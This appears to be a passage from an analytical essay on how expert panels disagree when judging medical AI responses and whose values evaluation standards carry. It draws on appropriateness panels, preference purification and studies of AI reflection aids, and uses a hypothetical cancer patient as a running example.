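The 2.4% figure from HealthBench measures only whether some physicians are stricter than others overall, so it does not necessarily contradict the finding that who was judging mattered a great deal among the psychiatrists. Suppose one physician approves every cautious response and rejects every reassuring one, while another does the reverse. If half of the responses are cautious and half are reassuring, each physician approves half of the total. Physician identity then explains none of the variation, even though the two disagree about every response.

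Differences in clinical philosophy could therefore account for some of the case-specific variation in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried letting each physician apply each criterion differently. This halved the share of variation due to the criteria, which suggests that individual physicians interpreted some criteria in their own way. The case-specific share stayed at 81.8%, so most of that variation must have another source.

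The same disagreement among judges can seem to come from one judge or from particular cases. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three language models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about twice as high among the models as among the examiners. Leaving out three answers on a point the rules didn't cover raised the examiners' alpha to 0.73, close to the models' 0.79. Keeping those answers but leaving out one particular examiner raised it to 0.76. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from how one examiner graded those three answers.

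The tasks differed too. HealthBench physicians decided whether a response met one narrow criterion. Scoring boundaries on a five-point scale leaves more room for a rater's general view of what AI systems should do. Jafari and her co-authors also chose only three psychiatrists, with different specialties and approaches, so one unusual rater made up a third of the panel. The same person would barely have affected the results among HealthBench's 186 physicians.

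These differences could explain the apparent conflict without either study being wrong. To test this, a few dozen psychiatrists could rate the same responses both on five-point scales and against narrow criteria. If they split into camps only on the five-point scales, the type of question would account for the conflict.

### Noise and principled disagreement

An evaluator interpreting a split panel needs to know whether the judges would give the same answers again. Borgohain and Mariathas use three terms from *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is a difference in overall strictness between judges, pattern noise is a judge's particular reaction to certain cases, and occasion noise is inconsistency in the same judge from one day to the next. Only repeated ratings can separate pattern noise from occasion noise, and neither the psychiatrists nor the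 HealthBench physicians rated anything twice.

Studies of breast biopsies suggest that occasion noise can be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which agreement among pathologists fell to 48% for atypia, a borderline diagnosis. Pathologists who looked at the same atypia slides a second time agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If experts disagree with themselves almost as often as with each other, there is little reason to attribute their disagreements to rival schools of thought.

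*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found a more stable kind of disagreement. Annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but agreement between annotators was modest, with an alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Being within one point is a lenient test, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the annotators had their own consistent ideas of what counts as similar.

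A stable disagreement can still be a mistake. A doctor who learned an outdated dose will give the same wrong answer every time. Disagreement is principled only if it survives a second rating and the correction of factual errors, and if the judges can give reasons that others accept as relevant but weigh differently. Rater C's demand for a disclaimer probably meets this test. Rater C gives 92% of responses the same score, so they are not guessing. Their reason is that an AI system can't know how isolated a user is or what help they can get, and Rater A could accept that reason without changing the score.

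### Facts and tone

As might be expected, experts in two studies of medical AI systems agreed more about whether answers were correct than about question difficulty or the quality of communication. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge whether AI systems had correctly filled in the missing part of a medical statement. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers, with an average kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were, with an alpha of 0.21. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) had three experts rate a chatbot for pregnant women in India. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.45 for correctness and 0.14 for the quality of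 communication.

Diabetes clinicians showed the opposite pattern, agreeing less about clinical accuracy than about empathy. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate answers to patients' questions about their glucose readings. An AI system wrote some of the answers and the clinicians wrote the rest, but no clinician rated their own. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single clinician's ratings was 0.087 for clinical accuracy and 0.324 for empathy.

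The AI system's answers scored about 1.1 points higher than the clinicians' on empathy but only 0.6 points higher on accuracy, so the difference in empathy was larger and easier for the raters to agree on. Their stronger agreement on empathy therefore doesn't show that clinicians know more about empathy than about diabetes. Much of the agreement on overall quality was evidently about which group of answers was better, since the ICC was 0.272 across all the answers but 0.154 among the AI system's answers alone and 0.045 among the clinicians'.

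The German physicians had an easier task. The AI systems they marked ranged from 18% to 66% correct, and they could see a reference answer, so judging correctness mostly meant comparing each response with it. Agreement about facts should be lower when several answers are acceptable and all of them are fairly accurate.

Agreement about tone depends on what the judges are looking for. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from AI systems. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. It may be easier to recognise an attempt to soothe someone than to decide whether the tone was appropriate. An evaluator who wants more agreement could ask what a response does before asking how good it is, but agreement on what it does would not settle how good it is.

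### More judges, clearer cases, discussion or a spread of opinion

Adding judges is the best way to reduce independent errors, but it does not reduce a bias that the judges share. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons that more than 700 clinicians made between AI responses. Surface features such as length and clarity explained the clinicians' preferences slightly better than their own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. Adding similar clinicians would have made the estimate of those preferences more precise, but not a better guide to safety.

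Adding a judge can produce a majority without resolving the disagreement. For most questions in the German study, two physicians rated each answer, and a third voted if they had not reached a majority. The third vote settled 91.6% of the 2,770 unresolved answers. But when two physicians are split between "correct" and "incorrect", a third vote for either label always produces a majority. The same physician cast all of the third votes, so one person's opinion decided most of the contested answers.

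Clearer cases help when judges fill gaps differently. Rater B said that each psychiatrist had to imagine who would receive a response and that "I might imagine a different person than you do". In the part of HealthBench with labels for uncertainty, physicians disagreed on about 19% of cases. If missing context caused the whole difference between 28.0% and 13.2%, supplying it would prevent almost a third of those disagreements. That would be worthwhile, even though Borgohain and Mariathas calculate that the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. But the extra details narrow the standard, because a verdict about one fully described patient may not apply to the next.

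Discussion is most useful for catching oversights. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend it for criteria such as whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The note either contains the instruction or doesn't, so a judge who missed it can look again. They also warn that judges who exchange reasons may converge on a wrong answer, and that two judges who agree may have made the same mistake. Checking only disputed cases would miss those mistakes, so they suggest also reviewing a random sample of agreements.

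Jafari and her co-authors doubt that discussion would have helped their psychiatrists. They think it would have required someone to give up a defensible philosophy, and that after longer training the ratings might have reflected conformity instead of judgment. This is persuasive on how much a disclaimer matters, but less so for the scores that may have depended on an ambiguous scale. The psychiatrists could have discussed their reasons and then rated the responses again in private, as participants in deliberative polls do. The researchers could then have compared the two sets of ratings to see which disagreements had been misunderstandings.

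When disagreements remain, the best option is to keep the spread of opinion. Jafari and her co-authors suggest that experts state their clinical philosophy before they start, so that each rating is labeled with the approach behind it. For questions on which clinicians can reasonably differ, such as whether a note is complete enough, Abou Mrad and colleagues would test whether an AI judge's verdict falls within the range of the clinicians' verdicts.

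A range of expert scores can be too loose a standard. If psychiatrists score the same response anywhere from 2 to 5, almost any score an AI judge could give falls within that range, and one careless rater can widen it further. Recording how many judges gave each score reduces this problem, because a score shared by nine of ten judges then counts for more than one given by a single dissenter. But a panel of three is too small to show how common each view is in the profession.

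Evaluators can also repeat their analysis with each judge as the standard. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists disagreed so much about an AI auditor's warnings that its measured accuracy depended on whose judgment the researchers used. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), the audiologists' agreement on exact scores was only moderate, with an ICC of 0.57 for one rater. This did not change the conclusion that they preferred the AI system's consultations, since every rater favoured it on average and it received the higher score in 107 of 115 direct comparisons.

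Ana's panel fails this check, because the verdict on her choice changes if the dissenting oncologist is the standard. Her evaluator should first make sure all five oncologists have the same records and the same description of her daily life, and then let them correct each other's forecasts. If they still vote four to one because they value the extra year differently, a larger panel would only give a better estimate of how many oncologists share each view, and would not make Ana's preference for the milder treatment a mistake.

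## Whose values the standard carries

Four of Ana's five oncologists voted for the stronger treatment, but if the organiser had chosen palliative care nurses or former patients instead, they might have voted the other way on the same records. The organiser also chose the question, and what is best for a patient like Ana may not be best for her. Somebody has to write the rules that turn the judges' answers into a score. If the standard is what Ana would want under better conditions, somebody also has to decide which conditions are better. Each of these decisions can build somebody's values into the standard before any judge gives a verdict.

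### How medical appropriateness panels work

Herman, Whitley and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of patient preferences and costs*, describe the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method as the most widely used and studied way of deciding which patients should have a medical procedure. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in the 1980s. They wanted to measure how often patients had procedures they didn't need or missed ones they did. Clinical trials rarely cover every kind of patient a doctor sees, so the method adds the judgment of specialists to the published evidence. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, set out the steps:

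1. Researchers review the evidence on a procedure and list the kinds of patient who might have it, often hundreds of them, by symptoms, medical history and test results.
2. They recruit a panel, traditionally of nine people, often from names that medical societies suggest.
3. Working alone at home, each panellist rates the procedure for each kind of patient from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms).
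4. The panellists meet for a day or two, see how everyone's ratings were spread, discuss them, and then rate each kind of patient again individually.
5. The researchers take the median rating. From 7 to 9 the procedure counts as appropriate, from 1 to 3 as inappropriate, and in between as uncertain. If the panel disagrees, it counts as uncertain whatever the median.

A nine-member panel counts as disagreeing when at least three members give ratings from 1 to 3 and at least three give ratings from 7 to 9. Nobody presses the panellists to agree. The meeting is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from fatigue and misunderstanding, and plenty of disagreement can remain. Park and Fink report on three panels that rated six procedures. For all but one unusual procedure, the panellists agreed on 42 to 56% of the kinds of patient after discussion and disagreed on 11 to 29%.

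A procedure is appropriate if its expected health benefit exceeds its expected harm "by a sufficiently wide margin that the procedure is worth doing", ignoring cost. Benefits include a longer life and less pain, and harms include death, anxiety and time off work. The definition does not specify how much pain an extra year of life is worth, so each panellist has to decide. Panellists must also picture an average patient in an average hospital. If Ana cares more than most people about having the energy to play with her grandchildren, a judgment that is right for the average patient could be wrong for her.

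Leaving out cost also changes a panel's ratings. Herman and colleagues cite a panel that rated an expensive drug for patients awaiting orthopaedic surgery. It found the drug appropriate in 66% of situations when it ignored the use of resources and in 53% when it took resources into account. Fitch and colleagues want doctors to decide first whether a procedure works, and would then bring patients, consumers and payers into the discussion. That order is sensible for a treatment that helps nobody. But doctors may rate a treatment as inappropriate because they think its side effects outweigh its benefits, and then a patient who would gladly accept those side effects joins the discussion too late.

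At least one panel did very well on questions of fact. Shekelle, Chassin and Park (1998), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria*, compared a panel's ratings of surgery to clear the neck arteries with the results of later randomised trials. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 kinds of patient, who accounted for almost 30% of the operations performed in 1981, and refuted none. This is good evidence that experts can predict which patients an operation will help, but weaker evidence about choices like Ana's, because no trial can show whether an extra year is worth the fatigue.

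### Surgeons and other panel members

A panel's verdict can depend on how many of its members perform the operation. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) re-examined a nine-member panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. Across 782 kinds of patient, the three vascular surgeons rated the operation's appropriateness 5.1 on average, and the other six doctors rated it 4.5. The panel also rated how necessary the operation was for 221 kinds of patient, where a high rating meant that it would be improper not to offer it. The surgeons averaged 6.8 and the others 5.8. The surgeons' ratings were also closer to the guidelines of their own professional societies.

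Suppose three surgeons rate an operation 8 for a certain kind of patient, and six other doctors rate it 5. The median is 5, so the operation counts as uncertain. If the organisers had instead recruited six surgeons who rated it 8 and three other doctors who rated it 5, the median would be 8 and the operation would count as appropriate. Neither panel would count as disagreeing, because nobody gave a rating of 3 or less. Herrin and colleagues warn that a panel's summary ratings can hide this kind of marked disagreement between groups of doctors.

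Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, found the same tendency across many studies: doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than doctors who don't. People are also more critical of performance criteria that apply to themselves. The review found no clear pattern in the differences between countries and little general evidence about the effect of other characteristics.

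Surgeons might rate their operations more highly because they know best how well patients recover, because they earn their living from operating, or because they already believed in surgery when they chose the profession. The ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations. If surgeons and other doctors gave the same estimates of deaths and complications but still rated the operation differently, better knowledge of those risks would not explain the difference.

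Hutchings and Raine prefer panels that mix specialties, and Fitch and colleagues report that most users of the method do too. But somebody has to choose the mixture. An American panel on procedures for narrowed heart arteries had three heart surgeons, three cardiologists who performed such procedures, one cardiologist who did not, and two internists. A Spanish panel had four heart surgeons, four cardiologists of each kind, and no internists, because internists in Spain don't make these decisions. A Dutch panel on enlarged prostates had only urologists, for a similar reason. Recruiting the people who already make the decisions gives a panel relevant experience, but it makes the panel less likely to notice if the wrong people are making them.

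Fitch and colleagues also advise organisers to avoid domineering people and those with rigid views on the subject. This probably improves the discussion, but it could exclude the only doctor who shares the priorities of a minority of patients. Even one member can change a panel's ratings. When Herman and colleagues reconvened a panel on back pain, its average ratings fell slightly at the meeting, entirely because a member who always gave higher ratings could not attend.

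### Inferring doctors' priorities from their choices

An appropriateness rating combines a doctor's forecasts with her priorities. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the priorities separately. Their instrument, ValuePrism, has 50 medical dilemmas, each with two recommendations that doctors consider reasonable. It uses four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. In one case, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. The researchers labelled holding the patient as promoting the values of benefit and avoiding harm, and as violating autonomy and justice.

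Twenty-five US-based physicians chose between two recommendations in each of the 50 cases without seeing the labels. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.244, and in 24 cases neither recommendation got more than 70% of the votes. Because the researchers had built the cases so that each choice would sacrifice some values for others, these figures don't show how often doctors disagree in ordinary practice.

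To infer someone's priorities, the researchers give each recommendation a score of +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. Let Δ<sub>v</sub> be the difference between the two recommendations' scores on value v, and p the probability that the person picks the first one. The method finds the weights w<sub>v</sub> that best fit

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ w<sub>v</sub>Δ<sub>v</sub>

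Suppose the first recommendation respects a patient's refusal of treatment at the expense of their health, and the second does the reverse. The difference between them is +2 for autonomy and −2 for benefit. If a doctor gives autonomy a weight of 0.5 and benefit a weight of 0.2, her log odds of choosing the first are 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so she respects the refusal about 65% of the time.

The researchers then convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%. If this doctor's weights for avoiding harm and justice are 0.2 and 0.1, autonomy's share is 54%. Doubling all four weights would describe someone with the same relative priorities who follows them more reliably, but autonomy's share would rise to 80%. The shares therefore reflect how predictable a person's choices are as well as what she values.

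Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the 25 physicians together. Chandak and colleagues also tested 12 language models, and eight were at least as close to the physicians' combined profile as most individual physicians were. For the other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, autonomy's share was only 6.1 to 12.8%. Differences in predictability are unlikely to explain such a large gap, because they don't change the order in which someone ranks the values.

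The labels could explain more. Eight physicians relabelled the cases, and pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the labels on average. With the new labels, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and two kept the same order for all four values. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed much less. ValuePrism is therefore better evidence about which models differ most from this panel than about what each model prioritises.

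The panel was also a convenience sample, recruited mostly through academic medical centres, and its members volunteered about an hour each. Doctors willing to do that may not have typical views on medical ethics. OpenAI partly funded the research, but its model was among the four outliers, so there is no obvious sign that the funding favoured the company.

### When one model advises everyone

Chandak and colleagues put each case to each model ten times. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. They were about as consistent on cases that divided the physicians as on the others. Rewording the cases changed fewer than 9% of the decisions of the three models tested, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original wording. Reversing the ethical considerations changed 23%, so the models were responding to more than surface wording.

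The physicians answered each case only once, so the study compares one model's consistency with disagreement among 25 people. A single doctor might have been just as consistent as a model. The important difference is how many patients each one advises. Suppose 1,000 patients face a dilemma on which doctors are split 60 to 40. If each patient sees a different doctor, about 400 will hear the minority recommendation, but if they all consult the same model, probably none will.

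Variety among doctors does not guarantee that patients get advice that suits them. A patient who values independence may happen to see a cautious doctor, but that patient can ask for a second opinion. Chandak and colleagues say that users of a medical AI system have no comparable protection. Consulting a second model could help, since the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but most patients will use whichever one their clinic or phone provides. They may also not realise that another recommendation was reasonable, or may think the answer is more balanced than it is, because the models usually mentioned the values on both sides before recommending one option.

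An evaluator who replaced an expert panel with one such model would get a very reliable standard, but that standard would apply one set of priorities to everyone.

### Who defines a desired response

Companies that build AI systems have to decide what counts as a good response, and they often ask clinicians for help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes changes to how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or emotional reliance on AI. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed. Some wrote ideal responses or analysed the models' responses, and others rated responses for safety or gave general advice.

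OpenAI wrote the guides that define ideal and undesired behaviour in these conversations, and outside experts reviewed its definitions. Judged against these guides, the company estimates that its update reduced responses that fall short of "desired behavior" by 65 to 80%. Clinicians separately reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. The two sets of figures use different conversations and compare against different earlier models, so the gap between them doesn't show that OpenAI's guides were more lenient than the clinicians.

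The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. At 74%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.48 if they approved half of the responses, but only about 0.19 if they approved 80%. The clinicians were divided on a substantial share of responses, and OpenAI had to decide what the model should learn from those responses.

Some of the guidance goes beyond clinical knowledge. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user prefers talking to AI systems over talking to real people. ChatGPT answers warmly, says it is there to add to the good things people provide, not to replace them, and asks what makes talking to it easier. Many people would approve of that response. Psychologists can explain that isolation often makes depression worse, but they have no special authority on whether a contented recluse ought to want more company, which is a question about how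 to live.

OpenAI has its own interests in the definition, but they may conflict. It benefits when people use ChatGPT often, and it suffers when the press or the courts blame ChatGPT for harming someone. These interests are a reason to examine the definition, but they don't show which way it is biased.

### Choosing the criteria for a good decision

Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput argue in *Evaluations of Decision Support Tools Are Preference-Sensitive and Interest-Conflicted* that every measure of a good decision reflects the preferences of the people who designed it. On their view, the quality of a decision does not exist until someone chooses the criteria and decides how much each one counts, whereas an appendix is inflamed whether or not anyone has defined inflammation. Counting all the criteria equally is also a choice. Designers tend to choose criteria that suit their interests, which include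 money, careers, reputations and loyalty to a theory.

The main example Dowie and his co-authors give is the habit of judging a medical decision by the quality of the deliberation that led to it, which they think neglects the choice itself. A patient could learn the facts, imagine each outcome carefully and still pick an option that fits her priorities badly. Dowie's group prefers tools that use the patient's stated priorities to calculate a score for each option. They develop such tools, and admit that their criticism reflects their own preferences and interests.

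*Measures of Decision Aid Quality Are Preference-Sensitive and Interest-Conflicted* shows how much the choice of criteria can affect a decision aid's rating. A separate team had scored 23 decision aids for women considering breast cancer screening on 47 items from the IPDAS Collaboration. Dowie and colleagues rescored the aids using only the five items they cared about most. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.89, so cutting most of the items had little effect on how the aids compared. But the new scores correlated at only 0.66 with scores on the items that IPDAS requires for certification, and only three of the 23 aids met the passing standard on all five items. One of those three fails the IPDAS standard because it has no policy for updates and doesn't explain what happens after a clear result. Another aid fails on the five items because it doesn't adequately describe how its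 makers selected the evidence.

This is a strong argument about how to weigh criteria against each other, but it doesn't make every criterion a matter of taste. An aid that gives the wrong rate of false alarms is worse on any criteria a patient would have reason to accept. A designer's interest in a criterion doesn't make it a bad one either. Dowie and colleagues want designers to declare their interests and to stop presenting any one measure as the gold standard, but they do not conclude that all measures are equally good.

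Anyone who judges Ana's AI adviser by how carefully it made her think has adopted the preference for deliberation that the critics object to. That preference may be a good one, but the critics would say that its supporters should defend it as a preference.

### Looking for a person's error-free preferences

Some economists hope to avoid imposing anyone else's values by working out what a person would choose if they made no mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this approach, which it calls "preference purification", following the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Researchers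 use a similar idea to estimate how much less sugary drink people would buy if they had a nutritionist's knowledge and perfect self-control.

Infante and colleagues cite an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who received a mug and could sell it back typically valued it at $7.12. Students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, so the difference seems irrational. But the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

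In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. An official who wants people to eat better might call the unhealthy choice the mistake. A worker might reply that the healthy choice was the mistake, because he made it after lunch, when he had forgotten how hungry he gets.

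According to Infante and colleagues, economists who call one of these choices a mistake assume that a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside each person, and that ordinary psychology stops this agent from getting what it wants. These economists don't explain how the inner agent thinks or where its preferences come from. If attention and feeling help form a person's preferences, removing their influence may leave no preference to recover.

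The objection has limits, as Infante and colleagues accept. Some households pay more than they need to for energy because the tariffs are complicated, even though every supplier sells the same thing. We can call this a mistake without positing an inner agent, since it is safe to assume that people would rather pay less. Choosing between two identical aspirins is similar, apart from any comfort a familiar brand provides.

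Ana's choice is more like the mug. Suppose she picks the stronger treatment when her doctor says she would lose a year of life with the milder one, but picks the milder one when he says she would gain a year with the stronger one. An evaluator can say that something has gone wrong, because her preference depends on the wording. But to say which choice reflects her true values, the evaluator needs a view about how much weight she ought to give to losing a year.

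Hausman responded to the criticism, and in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. *The econ within or the econ above* offers a defence that doesn't require an inner agent. It relies on whether a person's attitudes fit together, which is called structural rationality, rather than on how well she reasons. This makes the psychology less mysterious, but consistency alone would not settle Ana's choice, because she could become consistent by accepting either answer.

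The most respectful solution is to show Ana both descriptions and ask which of her answers she rejects. If she says that the word "cost" frightened her and she now wants to ignore it, she has made the correction herself. If she still feels torn, the evaluator has found no mistake to correct.

### Limiting experts to the facts

Experts' priorities would matter less if the experts gave only forecasts. Dowie and colleagues favour limiting panels to this role, because a panel's expertise concerns how well the options perform, not how much each result matters. McClellan and Brook (1992), in *Appropriateness of Care*, tried a version of this with the panel on surgery to clear the neck arteries. The experts estimated the chances of specific outcomes for 45 kinds of patient. The researchers built appropriateness ratings from these estimates and compared those ratings with the experts' overall verdicts.

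When experts forecast each outcome separately, it is harder for a surgeon to hide a preference for surgery in an overall recommendation. But somebody still has to decide which outcomes the experts should forecast, and a list of only strokes and deaths would leave out whether a patient can still lift her granddaughter.

If Ana's oncologists gave only forecasts, she could weigh the outcomes herself. But the evaluator would still not know whether the AI system improved her priorities, because the oncologists would not have judged them.

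### Patients on the panel and surveys of patients

Adding patients to a panel brings in people who have lived with the results, but their influence depends on the scoring rule. If eight doctors rate a treatment 7 and one patient rates it 2, the median is 7, the same as it would be without the patient. If six doctors rate it 7 and three patients rate it 2, the median is still 7, but the RAND/UCLA rules now count the panel as disagreeing and the treatment as uncertain. The three patients can prevent the panel from approving the treatment for everyone, which gives each future patient more reason to decide for herself.

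The organisers still have to choose whom to invite. Former patients who are well enough to attend may have had milder side effects than average. Healthy laypeople would represent the public better but would have to imagine the illness. Neither group can represent Ana if her priorities are unusual.

Surveys can reach far more patients than a panel can include. Herman and colleagues tested whether such data would change experts' minds about spinal manipulation, a hands-on treatment for back and neck pain. They reconvened two panels almost three years after the original ratings and presented the results of a large survey of people who used chiropractors. About two thirds of the patients wanted temporary relief or to stop the pain returning, rather than a cure. For 84%, avoiding surgery was very or extremely important to their decision to use a chiropractor.

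The survey led panellists to change very few of their ratings. One member of the back pain panel changed eight out of thousands, and five of the 11 members of the neck pain panel changed 162, or 2% of the total. Yet seven of the eight back pain panellists at the meeting and eight of the 11 neck pain panellists said that patients' preferences could change their ratings.

Some panellists explained that the individual patient's preference matters, not the average. That is a good reason to ignore a survey when treating one person, but it also suggests that panellists should not have been asked for a single rating for all similar patients. The survey may also have failed to persuade them because it covered only people who had already chosen the treatment, or because they did not want to revise hundreds of ratings. On the neck pain panel, two members made most of the changes, and one of them lowered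 ratings because patients who expect little from a treatment tend to do worse. That panellist used patients' attitudes to predict results, not to decide which results matter.

Panels sometimes have no data from patients and have to guess what they value. *Qualitative study of guideline panelists* (2023) followed four panels that surveyed their own members for these guesses. Most of the 25 panellists interviewed thought the survey helped them weigh benefits against harms, and the spread of answers helped them decide how strongly to recommend a treatment. Writing down a guess makes it easier to challenge, but it can still be badly wrong, as doctors' guesses about breast cancer patients' priorities were.

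### Publishing the weights

If a standard has to include somebody's priorities, its designers can at least disclose them. Dowie and colleagues put their analysis of the screening aids in an online spreadsheet, so that readers can weight the 47 items differently and see which aids then do best. A company could be similarly open about its definition of a desired response by publishing its guides and the cases on which its clinicians disagreed.

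For a choice like Ana's, it may be more useful to publish the point at which the verdict changes. Suppose a year with mild side effects is worth 0.9 of a healthy year to her, so two such years are worth 1.8. If a year on the stronger treatment is worth q, three years are worth 3q, and the stronger treatment is better for her when q is above 0.6. An oncologist who puts q at 0.7 and a nurse who puts it at 0.5 will recommend different treatments even if they agree on every forecast. Ana can use the 0.6 threshold to see what they disagree about and which of them she agrees with.

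The calculation assumes that Ana values every year equally, although she may care most about being alive when her granddaughter starts school. She may also find it hard to put a number on q, or may give a different number tomorrow. An evaluator could ask her several times and check whether her answers stay on the same side of 0.6.

If talking with the AI system lowered Ana's q from 0.7 to 0.5, the published weights would show exactly how that changed her choice, but not which number she should have used.

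## Judging AI reflection aids by these standards

A trial of AI reflection aids would produce figures like Ana's for every participant, one from before the conversation and one from after. The researchers would need a reference standard to judge which was better. Recent studies have mostly measured easier things, such as how well an AI system predicts a user's answers or which adviser users prefer.

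Designers of AI reflection aids aim at different stand-ins for good deliberation. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "the goal problem" in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* Some researchers count a chatbot as a success if it moves people's political views towards the middle of a scale. But someone who moves from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered the question, or may have been tired or deferred to a confident AI system.

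### Predicting a user's own answers

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) used reflective dialogue to build a reward model for each person, a program that scores an AI system's behaviour as that person would. In the main study, 21 participants watched a character pick apples on a small farm it shared with three others, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. They first discussed a few examples with an AI system, which guessed what mattered to them and suggested other features they might consider. A language model then used each participant's whole conversation to predict their judgments of new examples.

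The reference standard was the labels participants gave straight after the conversation. The predictions were 68% accurate, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In a smaller study, where nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk, the figures were 65% and 53%. A simple model trained on 30 of each participant's own decisions reached 79% in that study, so dialogue may be most useful when a developer has only a few examples. Participants labelled each example once, so it is unclear how close any of these figures is to the best possible score.

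A person's own labels are a good test of whether the AI system understood her, but not of whether reflection improved her judgment. Several participants changed their definition of respect after the AI system suggested something new. Suppose a participant at first cares only whether the character stays in its own orchard. The AI system asks whether the character should also clear up rubbish, and she decides that it should. Her labels now follow the new rule, and the AI system predicts them well because the rule is in the conversation. If the AI system had talked her into a foolish rule, its accuracy would have risen just as much.

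### Scoring the quality of a discussion

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that prepares people to discuss a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. The participants were 1,173 Americans in groups of three. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with the chatbot, which asked what they thought, what they were only assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video.

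The standard was the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists use to rate debates. Debates score higher when participants justify their positions, respect counterarguments and look for agreement, among other things. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

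Gemma 4, the language model that ran the chatbot, also scored the messages. People can pick up an AI system's language, since Rahman and colleagues found that participants' written advice kept words and ideas from their own conversations. If Gemma gives higher scores to arguments that sound like its own, some of the improvement could come from that. Li and his co-authors checked its scores against another model and against human judgments of 108 messages, and found them reliable. This makes a large distortion unlikely, but a sample that small could miss a slight bias towards the chatbot's users. To test for one, human raters could score whole discussions without knowing which groups had used the chatbot.

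Participants' opinions moved by similar amounts in all three conditions, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. The chatbot's users moved earlier, with 30% changing their rating before the group discussion, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. Li and colleagues do not count a change of opinion as good or bad, but they take the similar totals as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people. That inference is reasonable for these policies, especially as the average direction of change was also similar. But everyone then joined a group discussion, which may have corrected some of the chatbot's influence.

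Like Demski's check for legitimate reasoning, this standard could give Ana's adviser a high score whichever treatment she chose.

### Choosing an adviser

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people from the United States and Britain completed a questionnaire about their values and then considered eight everyday dilemmas. One was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a presentation. If a participant ranked caring for others above achievement, the researchers treated going to the party as the option that fit her values. One AI adviser recommended the party because being there shows care, and another recommended it because it would strengthen her reputation. A third appealed to care but recommended staying at home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

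Participants said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40% of cases, they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the other option. They picked the adviser that matched both their values and their supposed choice 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the choice 29% of the time.

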